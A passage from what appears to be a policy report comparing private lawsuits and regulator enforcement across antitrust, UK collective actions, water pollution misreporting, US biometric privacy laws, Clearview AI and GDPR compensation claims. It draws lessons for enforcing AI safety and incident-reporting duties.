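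Even the combined penalties probably leave many cartels profitable. In *Cartels as Rational Business Strategy* (2012), John Connor, an economist at Purdue University, and Lande added up fines, damages and the cost of prison terms. After allowing for the chance of escaping detection, they estimated that the total was only 9 to 21 percent of what adequate deterrence would require, and that penalties should be about five times higher. Their estimate depends on how many cartels go undetected, which nobody knows, and on how much cartels overcharge. In *How Much Do Cartels Overcharge?* (2015), Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni corrected for bias in earlier estimates and put the overcharge at about 16 percent, well below the median of 23 percent in Connor's data. The lower figure would reduce the estimated shortfall in penalties but not eliminate it.

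If triple damages and prison together do not make price-fixing unprofitable, ordinary damages are unlikely to deter AI developers from breaches that are equally hard to detect, such as skipping a safety test. Damages suits are more promising for injuries that users notice.

### When the government steps back

Private antitrust suits have continued under administrations that did little to enforce antitrust law themselves. AMD sued Intel in 2005, when George W. Bush was president and the Justice Department was bringing no major monopolisation cases. Intel agreed to pay AMD $1.25 billion in November 2009, a month before the FTC filed its own suit. In the foam case, the Justice Department had investigated the industry and closed its investigation without charging anyone.

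In a more recent example, tenants began suing RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in 2022, nearly two years before the Justice Department did. By the time the department settled with RealPage in November 2025, under President Trump, 26 property companies had agreed to pay the tenants more than $141 million. The department's settlement included no payment, but its civil antitrust suits usually seek a change in conduct rather than money, and RealPage did accept limits on the data it uses. The lack of a payment therefore doesn't prove regulatory capture. Still, the tenants could pursue their claims whatever the department decided.

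Private claimants still lose evidence when public enforcement weakens. A final judgment for the government counts as initial evidence of a breach in later private suits, and many cartel members confess to prosecutors in return for leniency. Politics also affects private suits through the courts. Dow said it settled because Justice Antonin Scalia's death had made an unfavourable ruling on class actions more likely.

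It is less clear whether ordinary courts can handle the evidence. In the Dow trial, the buyers' statistician estimated what prices would have been without a conspiracy by modelling how costs and demand had affected prices in other years. He put the overcharge at about $1.1 billion. Dow objected that he had picked the years and variables that gave a high figure. The appeals court treated this as a question for the jury, which had awarded little more than a third of his estimate without having to explain why.

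Michael Baye and Joshua Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, found that parties were less likely to appeal decisions by judges who had taken a basic economics course. The difference appeared in simpler cases but not in those with complex economic evidence. Appeals are an imperfect sign of error, since parties also appeal when a lot of money is at stake. Still, a short course for judges is probably not enough for disputes over the testing of AI models, where experts lack settled standards.

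### Following the regulator in Europe

European law makes it easier to sue after a regulator has acted. Under the EU's Antitrust Damages Directive of 2014, a national authority's final finding of a breach binds the courts of its own country, and courts elsewhere in the EU must accept it as at least initial evidence. European Commission decisions bind courts throughout the EU. Courts presume that a cartel caused harm, but claimants must still establish how much. They can recover their full loss with interest, but the directive bars anything more, including triple damages.

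After the European Commission fined Europe's largest truck makers for a cartel in 2016, buyers in many countries sued without having to prove the cartel again. The AI Act contains no equivalent rule. Unless one is added, users who sue after an AI Office decision may have to prove the breach again.

### Britain's specialist tribunal

The British government expected much the same pattern when it introduced opt-out claims for breaches of competition law in 2015. Instead, about 90 percent of the cases are stand-alone, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Opt-out collective actions regime review* (2025). The government had estimated that the regime would cost businesses £30.8 million a year. Claimants have since sought tens of billions of pounds, and legal fees alone have reached hundreds of millions.

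The Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court, hears these claims without a jury, in panels of three that often include an economist. This lets it decide economic questions one at a time. Walter Merricks, a former financial ombudsman, sued Mastercard in 2016 on behalf of 44 million people, arguing that its fees to retailers had raised shop prices. He valued the claim at £14 billion. The tribunal's early rulings removed about 95 percent of that, and he settled for £200 million in 2024, according to Monckton Chambers' *Merricks' Collective Settlement Proceedings* (2026). The case took about eight years to settle, but the tribunal's expertise kept the inflated claim from driving up the settlement.

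Private claimants in Britain are willing to sue the largest technology companies without waiting for a regulator, and they can win. In October 2025 the Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled that Apple had abused its dominance by overcharging for purchases in its App Store, with damages of up to £1.5 billion, in the first opt-out claim to succeed at trial. BEUC's *From Collective Harm to Redress* (2026), a newsletter from the European consumer federation, reports that in April 2026 the tribunal allowed further opt-out claims against Apple, over cloud storage, and Microsoft, over software licences.

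Distributing money to class members has gone much worse. In an early settlement, the train company Stagecoach South Western offered up to £25 million to passengers who had paid twice for part of a journey. The claimants' side hoped that 10 to 20 percent of the class, at least 140,000 people, would apply. Only 7,290 made valid claims, worth £216,485 in total, according to a summary by the Competition Appeal Tribunal. The case had cost the claimants' side £18.8 million.

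| Where the Stagecoach money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Passengers | £0.2m |
| A legal charity | £3.8m |
| Claimants' lawyers | £4.5m |
| Litigation funder | £1.3m |
| Insurers | £0.4m |

Landes and Posner's point that deterrence does not depend on who receives the money holds only if the company pays the same amount however many people claim. In this case, the amount Stagecoach owed depended partly on how many passengers applied. Arnold & Porter's *The CAT's Thinking on Settlement Fund Distribution* (2025) explains that Stagecoach had to pay only £10.2 million of the £25 million, plus £5.5 million it had separately promised towards costs.

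Mastercard, by contrast, must pay the full £200 million. An equal split would give each person about £4.50, which few would bother to collect, so the tribunal reserved £100 million for payments of £45 to £70 on the assumption that about 5 percent would apply. The American rate is similar. A 2019 FTC study found that an average of 4 percent of eligible class members submitted claims, according to the Law Society Gazette. The Gazette also reports that 47 percent of eligible British rail passengers claimed compensation for delays in 2023, so people will apply when they know and trust the scheme. An AI company that already has its users' payment details could refund them without requiring claims.

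The Mastercard case also tested whether a class can stay independent of the investor who pays for its lawyers. Innsworth, the funder, thought the £200 million settlement was too small and asked for £179 million of it. The tribunal approved the settlement and allowed Innsworth about £68 million, giving it a profit equal to half its investment. Innsworth challenged that decision in court and lost, and also began arbitration against Merricks. The two sides settled in August 2026, and the Law Society Gazette reports that payments to consumers should follow in the first half of 2027, more than ten years after the claim began. The tribunal's supervision protected the class, because holding out for more could have left consumers with nothing. In a later case, the tribunal found that most retailers had not passed the fees on to shoppers.

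Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) lists several changes that the government proposed in July 2026. Funders could again take a percentage of damages, which a 2023 Supreme Court ruling had prevented, but before certifying a claim the tribunal would have to examine its strength and likely benefit to class members more closely. Funders would normally receive their share when the tribunal awards damages, before consumers apply. A funder who is paid from unclaimed money gains when few people come forward, and this change would remove that incentive.

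Other proposals would rely more on the regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, which could order companies to compensate customers. The first company to report an unknown cartel would normally be immune from damages. Immunity might expose more cartels, at the expense of some victims. It is uncertain when any of this will become law. The Global Legal Post's *A new direction for UK collective actions?* doubts that it will be a priority for the new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The tribunal has already become stricter about certification, according to RPC's *CAT Collective Proceedings* (2026).

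The proposals would keep opt-out claims limited to competition law for now, although the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is considering whether to allow them in consumer law. While the limit remains, British users of a dangerous AI product can bring an opt-out claim only if they can present the danger as a competition problem.

### The water companies' missing spills

Carolyn Roberts, a professor, tried a similar approach to sewage pollution. Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, limits how much each regional monopoly can collect from its customers, and raises the limit for companies that do better than their pollution targets. Roberts alleges that six companies underreported pollution incidents, and that Ofwat therefore let them charge too much. She sued on behalf of millions of households, arguing that misleading the regulator was an abuse of a dominant position.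 Travers Smith's *Could the floodgates be opened?* puts the claim at up to £1.5 billion.

The obstacle was a clause in the Water Industry Act 1991. When a company breaches its licence, the clause limits customers to the remedies that legislation provides for that breach, unless they would have a claim even if the conduct were not a breach. In 2024 the Supreme Court asked whether the breach was an "essential ingredient" of the claim. It let a canal owner sue a water company for discharging sewage into the canal, because polluting someone's property is a wrong regardless of any licence. In an earlier case, a homeowner could not sue over flooding from an overloaded sewer because he complained that the company had failed to build a new one, and only the statute required it to build sewers.

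In March 2026, two of the three Court of Appeal judges in *Roberts v Severn Trent Water* decided that the customers' claim was like the homeowner's. They reasoned that Ofwat was misled only because it assumed the companies had obeyed their duty to report accurately. Without that duty, a company could have reported all its incidents or none, and the accuracy of its figures would not have mattered. They also thought it unrealistic to separate the claim from a regulatory scheme that grants the companies their monopolies, controls their prices and has its own penalties.

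Lord Justice Zacaroli disagreed. He reasoned that if a company has ten incidents and reports six, the figure is wrong regardless of its licence, because Ofwat's calculation is supposed to use the real number. The duty to report might explain why Ofwat trusted the companies, but customers would have the same claim even if Ofwat had never considered the duty. His reading is closer to the wording of the clause. The majority instead asked what Parliament must have intended, but it is hard to see why Parliament would have wanted to protect a company that deceives its regulator from claims by customers who pay more as a result.

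Customers now have to rely on Ofwat. It can fine the companies, but the fines go to the government. In earlier misreporting cases, it accepted companies' promises to repay customers. It believes it could order repayment but has never tested that power. *When price control regulation becomes a shield for the monopolist* (2026), an article by the claimant law firm Leigh Day, notes that Ofwat faces accusations of regulatory capture. The Supreme Court will hear Roberts's appeal in February 2027.

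### What a similar rule would do to AI incident reports

AI laws rely on the same kind of self-reporting. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

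Suppose the company behind the health chatbot learns of forty cases of dangerous advice on drug doses and reports only four. If the reporting law had a clause like the Water Industry Act's, the outcome would depend on whom the company had deceived.

| The claim | Does it need the reporting duty? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An injured user says the company carelessly released a dangerous product | No, though the hidden cases are useful evidence | Can proceed |
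| Subscribers say the company advertised that only four cases had occurred | No, because the company misled them directly | Can proceed |
| Users say the regulator would have withdrawn the chatbot if it had known of all forty | Yes | Barred |

Most injured people would therefore keep their claims. The users in the last row would lose theirs, although they are complaining about a regulator that failed to act because the company hid information from it. A small office with no other source of information is especially easy to deceive.

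The rule could also make a legal duty worse for claimants than a voluntary promise. Zacaroli considered the case of a regulator that merely expected accurate reports, and the majority accepted that, in a narrow sense, customers might then have had a remedy. Many AI developers began with voluntary promises to share safety information. A badly drafted statute that made such a promise a legal duty could remove a private claim.

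The ruling does not bind courts in the EU or the United States, and the AI Act has no comparable clause. American courts have nevertheless reached a similar result without such a clause. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients said that a consultant had lied to the Food and Drug Administration to get bone screws onto the market. The Supreme Court ruled that federal law blocked their claims, because policing fraud against the agency was the agency's job. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a patient who had lost an arm sue a drug company over an inadequate warning. If Congress created a federal duty to report AI incidents, developers would probably cite *Buckman* against anyone who sued over a false report.

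There is a reasonable argument for protecting reports from litigation, since a company that expects every report to lead to a lawsuit will define "incident" as narrowly as it can. But Roberts sued over incidents that the companies allegedly left out, and the threat of such suits gives companies a reason to report more. Legislators could bar the use of honest reports as evidence in private suits while expressly preserving users' right to sue over incidents a company concealed.

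## Biometric privacy law with and without private suits: Illinois, Texas and Washington

Antitrust suits are available throughout the United States, so their record cannot show how companies would behave without them. State laws on biometric data, such as fingerprints and face scans, allow a rough comparison. Illinois, Texas and Washington all restrict how companies collect this data, but only the Illinois law has a private right of action, which lets people sue over violations.

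Illinois's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a company to tell people in writing what biometric data it is collecting, why, and for how long, and to get their written consent before collecting it. The company must also publish a policy on when it will destroy the data, and it may not sell the data at all. Legislators reasoned that a person can change a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint.

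The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* imposes similar duties but does not require anything in writing. The Washington State Legislature's *Biometric Identifiers* (2017) is much weaker. A company can comply by giving notice, obtaining consent or offering a way to opt out, and the law does not cover data generated from photographs.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
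| In force since | 2008 | 2009 | 2017 |
| Before collecting data | Written notice and written consent | Notice and consent | Notice, consent or an opt-out |
| Does it apply to faces scanned from photographs? | Yes, according to most courts | Yes, according to the attorney general | No |
| Sanction | $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one (or the actual loss, if higher), lawyers' fees, injunctions | Up to $25,000 per violation | Penalties under the state's consumer protection act |
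| Who can enforce it | Any person "aggrieved" by a violation | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

### Thirteen years without a case

The Texas law took effect in April 2009, but the state's attorney general did not file a public case under it until 2022, when he sued Meta and then Google. Ken Paxton, who brought both cases, had held the office since 2015, so the wait for a willing official does not fully explain the delay.

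Illinois residents were also slow to sue, and hardly anyone did before 2015, when Facebook users challenged a feature that recognised faces in photographs and suggested whom to tag. Claimants have since filed well over a thousand suits, most of them against employers whose timeclocks scan workers' fingers or hands.

Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay its Illinois users $650 million, turn face recognition off by default, and delete the face data of class members who did not consent. In November 2021 it shut the system down worldwide. Texas sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, three months later and settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024. The Texas settlement was the first under the state's biometric law, according to the Texas Lawbook's *Texas Emerges as a Leading Force in State Privacy Law Enforcement*.

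Private claimants sued before the regulator did, the reverse of the usual order. Facebook had already removed the feature when Texas sued, so the Texas case cannot have caused its removal. The Illinois suit probably contributed, though Facebook cited wider public concern and the lack of clear rules.

Texas still recovered large sums once it acted. The Facebook settlements in Illinois and Texas each come to about $50 per state resident. Google paid $100 million in Illinois, or about $8 per resident, and agreed in 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion, or more than $40 per resident. The Texas sum also settled claims over location tracking and private browsing. A determined attorney general can therefore recover at least as much as a class action. But the Texas money went to the state rather than to the people scanned, and the state hired private law firms for its case against Meta.

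Private suits reached many more companies. Class actions also led to settlements of $92 million with TikTok and $35 million with Snap. A logistics company agreed to pay $925,000 over its timeclocks (Aljets, 2026, *ITS Technologies & Logistics settles biometric privacy class action for $925,000*). An attorney general responsible for a whole state is unlikely to pursue an employer that small.

Washington's biometric law has not led to a settlement on the scale of those in Illinois or Texas. This is weak evidence about the effect of private suits, because the law excludes data generated from photographs and so would not have covered Facebook's tagging feature anyway. Eduverse's *Washington — RCW 19.375 (biometric identifiers)* explains that the state has since passed a separate health data law that covers biometrics and, unlike the biometric law, allows private suits.

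Legislators can also narrow a law that only the state enforces. Since January 2026, the Texas law has exempted biometric data used to develop AI systems, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual. A bill in the Texas Legislature would have let individuals sue for the $25,000 penalty, but the current law does not allow this.

### What companies changed

The clearest evidence that companies changed their behaviour is the products they withheld from particular states. In 2018 Google released an app feature that matched users' selfies to faces in paintings, but blocked it in Illinois and Texas. Sony did not sell its robot dog, which recognises its owners' faces, in Illinois. In 2025 Amazon added recognition of familiar visitors to its Ring doorbells, but not in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon.

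Google's decision counts against the view that only private suits deter companies. By 2018 Texas had never brought a public case under its law, yet Google treated the state like Illinois. The possible penalty of $25,000 per violation may have worried Google's lawyers even if a case was unlikely, or the Illinois suits may have made them more careful about any similar law.

Some of these withdrawals may also be evidence of over-deterrence. In May 2022, soon after Texas sued, Meta turned off face filters and avatars in Texas and Illinois, while insisting that they did not use face recognition. It later restored them in Texas for users who agreed on a consent screen. For those users, the law's lasting effect was the added request for consent. Consent laws are meant to produce such requests, but the gain in privacy is modest if people agree without reading.

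Comparing states may understate the effect of private suits, because companies often change a product everywhere. When Facebook shut down face recognition worldwide, people in Washington benefited as much as people in Illinois. A comparison of the two states would show no difference, even if the Illinois suit had caused the change.

Not every change came from a biometric law. HireVue, whose software assesses job candidates in video interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing their faces. A privacy group had already complained to the FTC about the company, and the Illinois class action came a year after the announcement. HireVue settled that case for $3.75 million, or about $150 per claimant, according to Open Class Actions' *HireVue $3.75M BIPA Settlement* (2026).

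### The charge of excessive liability

The Illinois law became a major source of litigation after the state's Supreme Court decided *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* in 2019. An amusement park had scanned a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without telling his mother or getting her consent. According to the Illinois State Bar Association's summary, the court ruled that he did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Every worker who had used a fingerprint timeclock without signing a consent form now had a claim worth at least $1,000.

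In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the same court ruled that a company breaks the law each time it scans someone, not just the first time. A worker who clocks in and out 200 days a year for five years is scanned 2,000 times, so at $1,000 per scan the employer would owe that worker $2 million. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that its liability could exceed $17 billion. The court acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability" but left the legislature to fix it, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

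The legislature did so in August 2024. Repeated scans of the same person by the same method now count as one violation, so the worker in the example could recover $1,000 instead of $2 million. The legislature also made clear that an electronic signature counts as written consent, which makes compliance cheaper.

The amendment did not say whether it applied to cases already filed. *7th Circ. Takes Up BIPA Amendment's Retroactivity* (Bott, 2026) reports that, during a hearing on the question, a judge remarked that "billions of dollars of consequences" seemed to depend on how the court labelled the change. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled that the limit applies to those cases. Its ruling does not bind the Illinois state courts, but Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink anyway.

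The sums that companies agreed to pay are far below the ones that alarmed them:

| Company | Possible liability | Settlement | Settlement per class member |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Castle | $17 billion (its own estimate) | $9.4 million | About $1,000 |
| BNSF, a railway | $228 million (after a jury verdict) | $75 million | About $1,600 |
| Facebook | $6.9 billion (at $1,000 per user) | $650 million | About $94 |

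White Castle paid less than a thousandth of the damages it had estimated it could owe, partly because judges have discretion over damages under the Illinois law. In BNSF's case, the judge first awarded $5,000 to each of 45,600 truck drivers whose fingerprints the railway had scanned at its gates. He withdrew the award because *Cothron* had described damages as discretionary, and the railway settled before a new trial.

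So the largest figures are poor evidence of what the law costs. Critics have a better argument about who pays. White Castle paid about ten times as much per person as Facebook, although scanning employees' fingers at a timeclock is much less intrusive than recognising faces across a social network. Facebook's settlement was less than three days of its 2020 revenue. A court is unlikely to award billions of dollars, so lawyers for a very large class probably have to settle for less per person.

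The 2024 amendment does not solve this problem, because it limits damages per person and not in total. In a pending case, Apple's Illinois users say its Photos app scanned faces without consent. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that as many as 6.5 million people could seek $5,000 each, or $32.5 billion in total. Apple failed to overturn the class certification in July 2026, and *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (Holland, 2026) reported in October that the company had also failed to avoid a trial.

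Public enforcement can also create high potential liability. Huffman and Treas (2022), lawyers at Holland & Knight, warned that a single scan could violate the Texas law in several ways, with a penalty of up to $25,000 for each. One violation for each of 20 million users would expose a company to up to $500 billion in penalties, though an attorney general can choose to seek less.

Whether large damages deter too much depends on how clear the duty is. An employer can easily avoid liability over a time clock by asking workers to sign a form. Apple's liability is less clear. Apple says that the app turns faces into numbers that nobody can turn back into a face, that the company cannot access those numbers, and that it does not know who appears in a user's albums. The claimants reply that Apple stores the data on its servers. A similar suit against Samsung failed because users had not plausibly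 alleged that the company had their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. That ruling gives companies a useful incentive to keep face data on people's own devices, but it came only after years of litigation. Developers with a duty to test an AI model "adequately" would be closer to Apple's position than the employer's, because they would be less sure what the law required.

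### Who received the money

Nearly 1.6 million users, about 22 percent of the class, claimed money from the Facebook settlement and received roughly $400 each. That claim rate was far above the 4 percent average that the FTC found. More people filed claims because Facebook could notify class members on its own site and because the payment was large enough to be worth a few minutes' effort. The judge helped increase the payment, as Facebook raised its offer from $550 million after he questioned whether that was enough. The lawyers received $97.5 million, or 15 percent of the settlement.

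Workers generally receive more. In the logistics company's settlement, each worker could expect about $964, and a car-parts maker agreed in 2026 to a $9 million settlement that pays about $900 each, according to Aljets (2026), in *$9 million settlement ends Thermoflex BIPA class action lawsuit*. These sums are generous for a missing consent form and probably exceed any harm many of the workers suffered.

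### Breaches that only create a risk

Illinois courts accept claims without any injury beyond the violation itself, but federal courts require a concrete injury under the doctrine of standing. This requirement comes from the US Constitution, which limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that breaking a statute does not automatically cause a concrete injury. For example, the Court found it hard to imagine how publishing the wrong postcode for someone could harm them.

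In the class action *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had put false terrorist alerts in the files of 8,185 people. Only the 1,853 people whose files it had sent to other businesses could claim damages. The court compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. The risk that TransUnion would send those files later was not enough for damages, though an imminent and substantial risk can justify an injunction.

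A year before *TransUnion*, the Seventh Circuit applied *Spokeo* to the Illinois law in *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020), a case about vending machines that scanned customers' fingerprints. The court held that taking a fingerprint without informed consent is a concrete injury because the customer loses the chance to refuse. It found no concrete injury in the company's failure to publish a policy on destroying the data, because the company owes that duty to the public in general.

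Many AI safety obligations, such as documenting tests, publishing safety plans or reporting incidents, resemble the duty to publish a policy. If a developer skipped a test for dangerous abilities and nothing went wrong, a user who sued for damages in federal court would probably lack standing, as did the 6,332 people in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* whose files the company had not shared with outside businesses.

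State courts can still hear such claims if the statute allows them. When Clearview AI moved an Illinois suit to federal court, the plaintiffs argued that they had alleged no concrete injury. The Seventh Circuit agreed in 2021 and sent the case back to state court, which did not require one.

### Clearview AI

Clearview copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to turn each face into a numerical description. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger can see other photographs of that person and the pages they came from. After the *New York Times* described the business in January 2020, two sets of claimants used the Illinois law against it in different ways.

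The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview AI in May 2020, together with organisations that work with survivors of sexual violence, sex workers and others with reason to fear being identified. The May 2022 settlement permanently banned Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals access to its database nationwide. It also barred sales to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric*. Illinois residents gained the right to block their faces from search results, and Clearview had to spend $50,000 on advertisements telling them so, as PetaPixel's *Clearview AI banned from selling face database to private companies* (2022) reported.

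The ban changed less than it appears to. Clearview had already said in 2020 that it would stop working with private companies, according to ETCentric's *Clearview to Limit Sales After Settling Illinois Privacy Lawsuit*. The settlement still let it serve banks and sell companies its algorithm without the database, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Clearview AI agrees to limit sales of its facial recognition database* notes. Police outside Illinois could remain customers. Still, the settlement turned a promise that Clearview could have abandoned into a court order and cost the company only $250,000 in lawyers' fees, which is an impressive result for a case about how a company uses AI.

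The class actions sought money, and Clearview had very little. A retired judge who mediated the talks said the company could not pay even a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars. This is Shavell's problem of the injurer who cannot pay. The lawyers therefore agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if the company went public or somebody bought it. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17 percent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval.

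The stake was worth about $51.75 million in January 2024, but the class included almost everyone in the United States whose face was online. Each Illinois resident would receive ten shares of the money, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. If everyone in the country qualified and claimed, an Illinois resident would receive about 72 cents and most other Americans about 7 cents, before lawyers' fees. Few people would claim, so actual payments would be larger.

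The settlement did not require Clearview to change anything. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that it effectively made class members endorse the conduct they were suing over, because they would receive more money if Clearview grew. Several states complained that it did not offer people nationwide a way to opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

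The Seventh Circuit rejected the settlement in July 2026 because every representative who approved it came from one of the four favoured states, so nobody had bargained for the people who would receive one share. All eight original representatives had refused to agree, and the lead lawyer had replaced them. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, called this a potential "red flag". He wrote that neither the stake nor the lack of an injunction required rejecting the settlement, since the ACLU had already won the strongest available order and insisting on more might have bankrupted the company before it paid anyone.

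The court was right to send the settlement back, but it is discouraging that the people in the database have received no money more than six years after the first suits. The litigation put pressure on Clearview. According to a court filing described in Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, investment and government contracts stopped coming in while it lasted. A company that must raise money from investors may fear such losses more than a distant judgment.

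Clearview also responded to laws that give individuals little or no right to sue. Hamilton noted that when California and Virginia passed general privacy laws covering biometric data, Clearview either extended its opt-out programme to the state or stopped doing business there. Only the attorney general can enforce Virginia's law, and California lets individuals sue only over data breaches.

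## Group claims under European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets regulators impose fines and individuals sue, two forms of enforcement that Illinois and Texas kept separate. The regulation covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person, including much of the data that companies use to train and run AI systems. Companies need a legal ground to use this data, such as the person's consent, and must explain what they do with it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

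People who suspect a breach can complain to a national data protection authority for free. They can also ask a court to stop the breach, or claim compensation under Article 82. Article 80(1) lets them give a non-profit organisation a mandate to complain, sue and, if national law allows, claim compensation on their behalf. Article 80(2) lets member states allow these organisations to complain or sue without a mandate. It does not mention compensation, and claims worth billions of euros now depend on what that omission means.

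### One regulator for most of the industry

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with a lead authority, the regulator in the country where it has its main European office. The lead authority for Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and Amazon's is the Luxembourg regulator. Regulators in other countries can object to the lead authority's draft decisions, and if the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national authorities, settles the dispute. Companies therefore avoid having to deal with 27 regulators, but people throughout the EU have to depend on one of them.

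The Irish commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half a percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies can appeal first.

Decisions also take years. The Irish Times reported that the commission fined Google €403 million in September 2026 for unlawfully using people's location data, after an investigation that began in 2020. The complaints behind it dated from 2018, and Google had changed several of its practices in the meantime. Rudl (2026) called Ireland a bottleneck in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, an article on the German site netzpolitik.org.

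Workload is part of the explanation. The commission received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, 45 percent more than the year before, and concluded 11,734, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report*. It completed four large inquiries. Brennan (2026) reported in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* that complaints are rising partly because people now use AI to write them. In 2024 the commission had about 250 staff and a budget of about €28 million, which was less than the average hourly revenue of Google's parent company.

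Still, 250 people is more than three times the number who enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in Brussels. If a regulator that size needs eight years to get from a complaint to a fine, hiring more staff may not make the AI Office fast.

The charge of capture rests on different evidence. In a case about personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram, the Irish commission accepted Meta's argument that its contract with users was a sufficient legal ground. The other regulators disagreed, and the Board overruled the commission. Meta's fines, announced in January 2023, totalled €390 million, several times what the commission had proposed. Later that year the Board made the commission fine Meta €1.2 billion for sending data to the United States, although the commission had not wanted to impose a fine. In 2025 the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist,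 as one of the country's three data protection commissioners.

The commission has pointed out to its critics that it has imposed more in fines than any other authority in the EU. It also argues that its large cases raise new legal questions, and that companies will exploit any procedural mistake in court. Recent setbacks give that argument some weight. The commission is reconsidering a ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, but a court annulled the fine, and the authority was working on a new decision in August 2026, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026).

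Slowness is therefore weak evidence of capture. The disputes over Meta are better evidence, because the commission repeatedly took a more lenient position than its counterparts on the same facts. Even those disputes could reflect honest disagreement about the law. An EU regulation adopted in November 2025 will set deadlines for cross-border investigations, which should reduce delays but not leniency.

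### What noyb's complaints achieved

The Austrian lawyer Max Schrems founded noyb, short for "none of your business", in Vienna in 2017 to enforce data protection law through complaints and lawsuits. By late October 2026 it had brought 890 cases, of which 408 were still pending. By its own count, its work has led to €2 billion in fines, most of it from two decisions against Meta in 2023. The regulator that noyb criticises most issued both decisions, after other regulators had intervened.

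Because of those complaints, Meta gave up the contract argument and, since November 2023, has let European users choose between accepting tracking and paying for a subscription. The gain is limited, since users must pay for privacy that noyb says the law already gives them, and it took more than five years.

In June 2024 noyb complained to 11 national authorities about Meta's plan to train AI models on European users' posts. Meta postponed the plan eight days later, at the Irish Data Protection Commission's request. A regulator can ask for a delay without first proving a breach, so a complaint before a launch can halt a plan in days rather than the years it takes afterwards. But the delay lasted less than a year. Meta went ahead in May 2025 with a revised notice and objection form, after a court in Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request to stop it from using the data.

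Complaints also target little-known companies. In October 2026 Norway's regulator fined Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, €8.5 million over data from the dating app Grindr, six years after noyb complained. The same month, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, accusing it of illegally monitoring European workers on Outlier, a platform where people help train AI models.

All these cases rest on the GDPR, which legislators can still weaken. In October 2026, EU governments approved changes to it that would, according to noyb, open "massive loopholes" for AI companies. Even under the present law, fines go to the state, and anyone who wants compensation has to go to court.

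### What a loss of control is worth

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the basic rule on compensation in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21). Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political preferences from details such as their age and address. One man, upset at being linked to a party he did not support, claimed €1,000. In May 2023 the court ruled that to receive compensation, a claimant must show that the breach caused some damage, though distress can count and the damage need not be serious. National courts decide the amount, which must compensate the victim and not punish the company.

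Unlike the Illinois biometric law, the GDPR requires claimants to show harm, but it accepts intangible harm. In a later case over a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice ruled that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can be enough.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice went further in November 2024, ruling that losing control of personal data is damage in itself. Strangers had used a Facebook feature for finding friends by phone number to collect data on about 533 million users, and the data appeared online in 2021. One user sued for at least €1,000. Under the ruling, he did not have to prove that anybody had misused his data or that he was afraid they would. The court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate and sent the case back to the appeals court.

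| Case | What the company or institution did | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|
| *Österreichische Post* (2023) | Guessed political preferences | €1,000 claimed, with the amount left to Austrian courts |
| Facebook scraping, Germany (2024) | Failed to protect phone numbers and other data | €250 at first, then nothing on appeal, then a suggestion of about €100 |
| *Bindl v Commission* (2025) | Sent a website visitor's internet address to the United States | €400 |
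| Meta tracking tools, Leipzig (2025) | Tracked a user across other websites and apps | €5,000 from a court of first instance |

The awards in the table differ by a factor of 50, and the gravity of the breaches explains only part of that, so a company can't learn much from them about what a breach would cost. The German figure has the clearest implications for deterrence. The scraping affected about six million people in Germany, so €100 each would cost Meta €600 million, but only if people can claim together.

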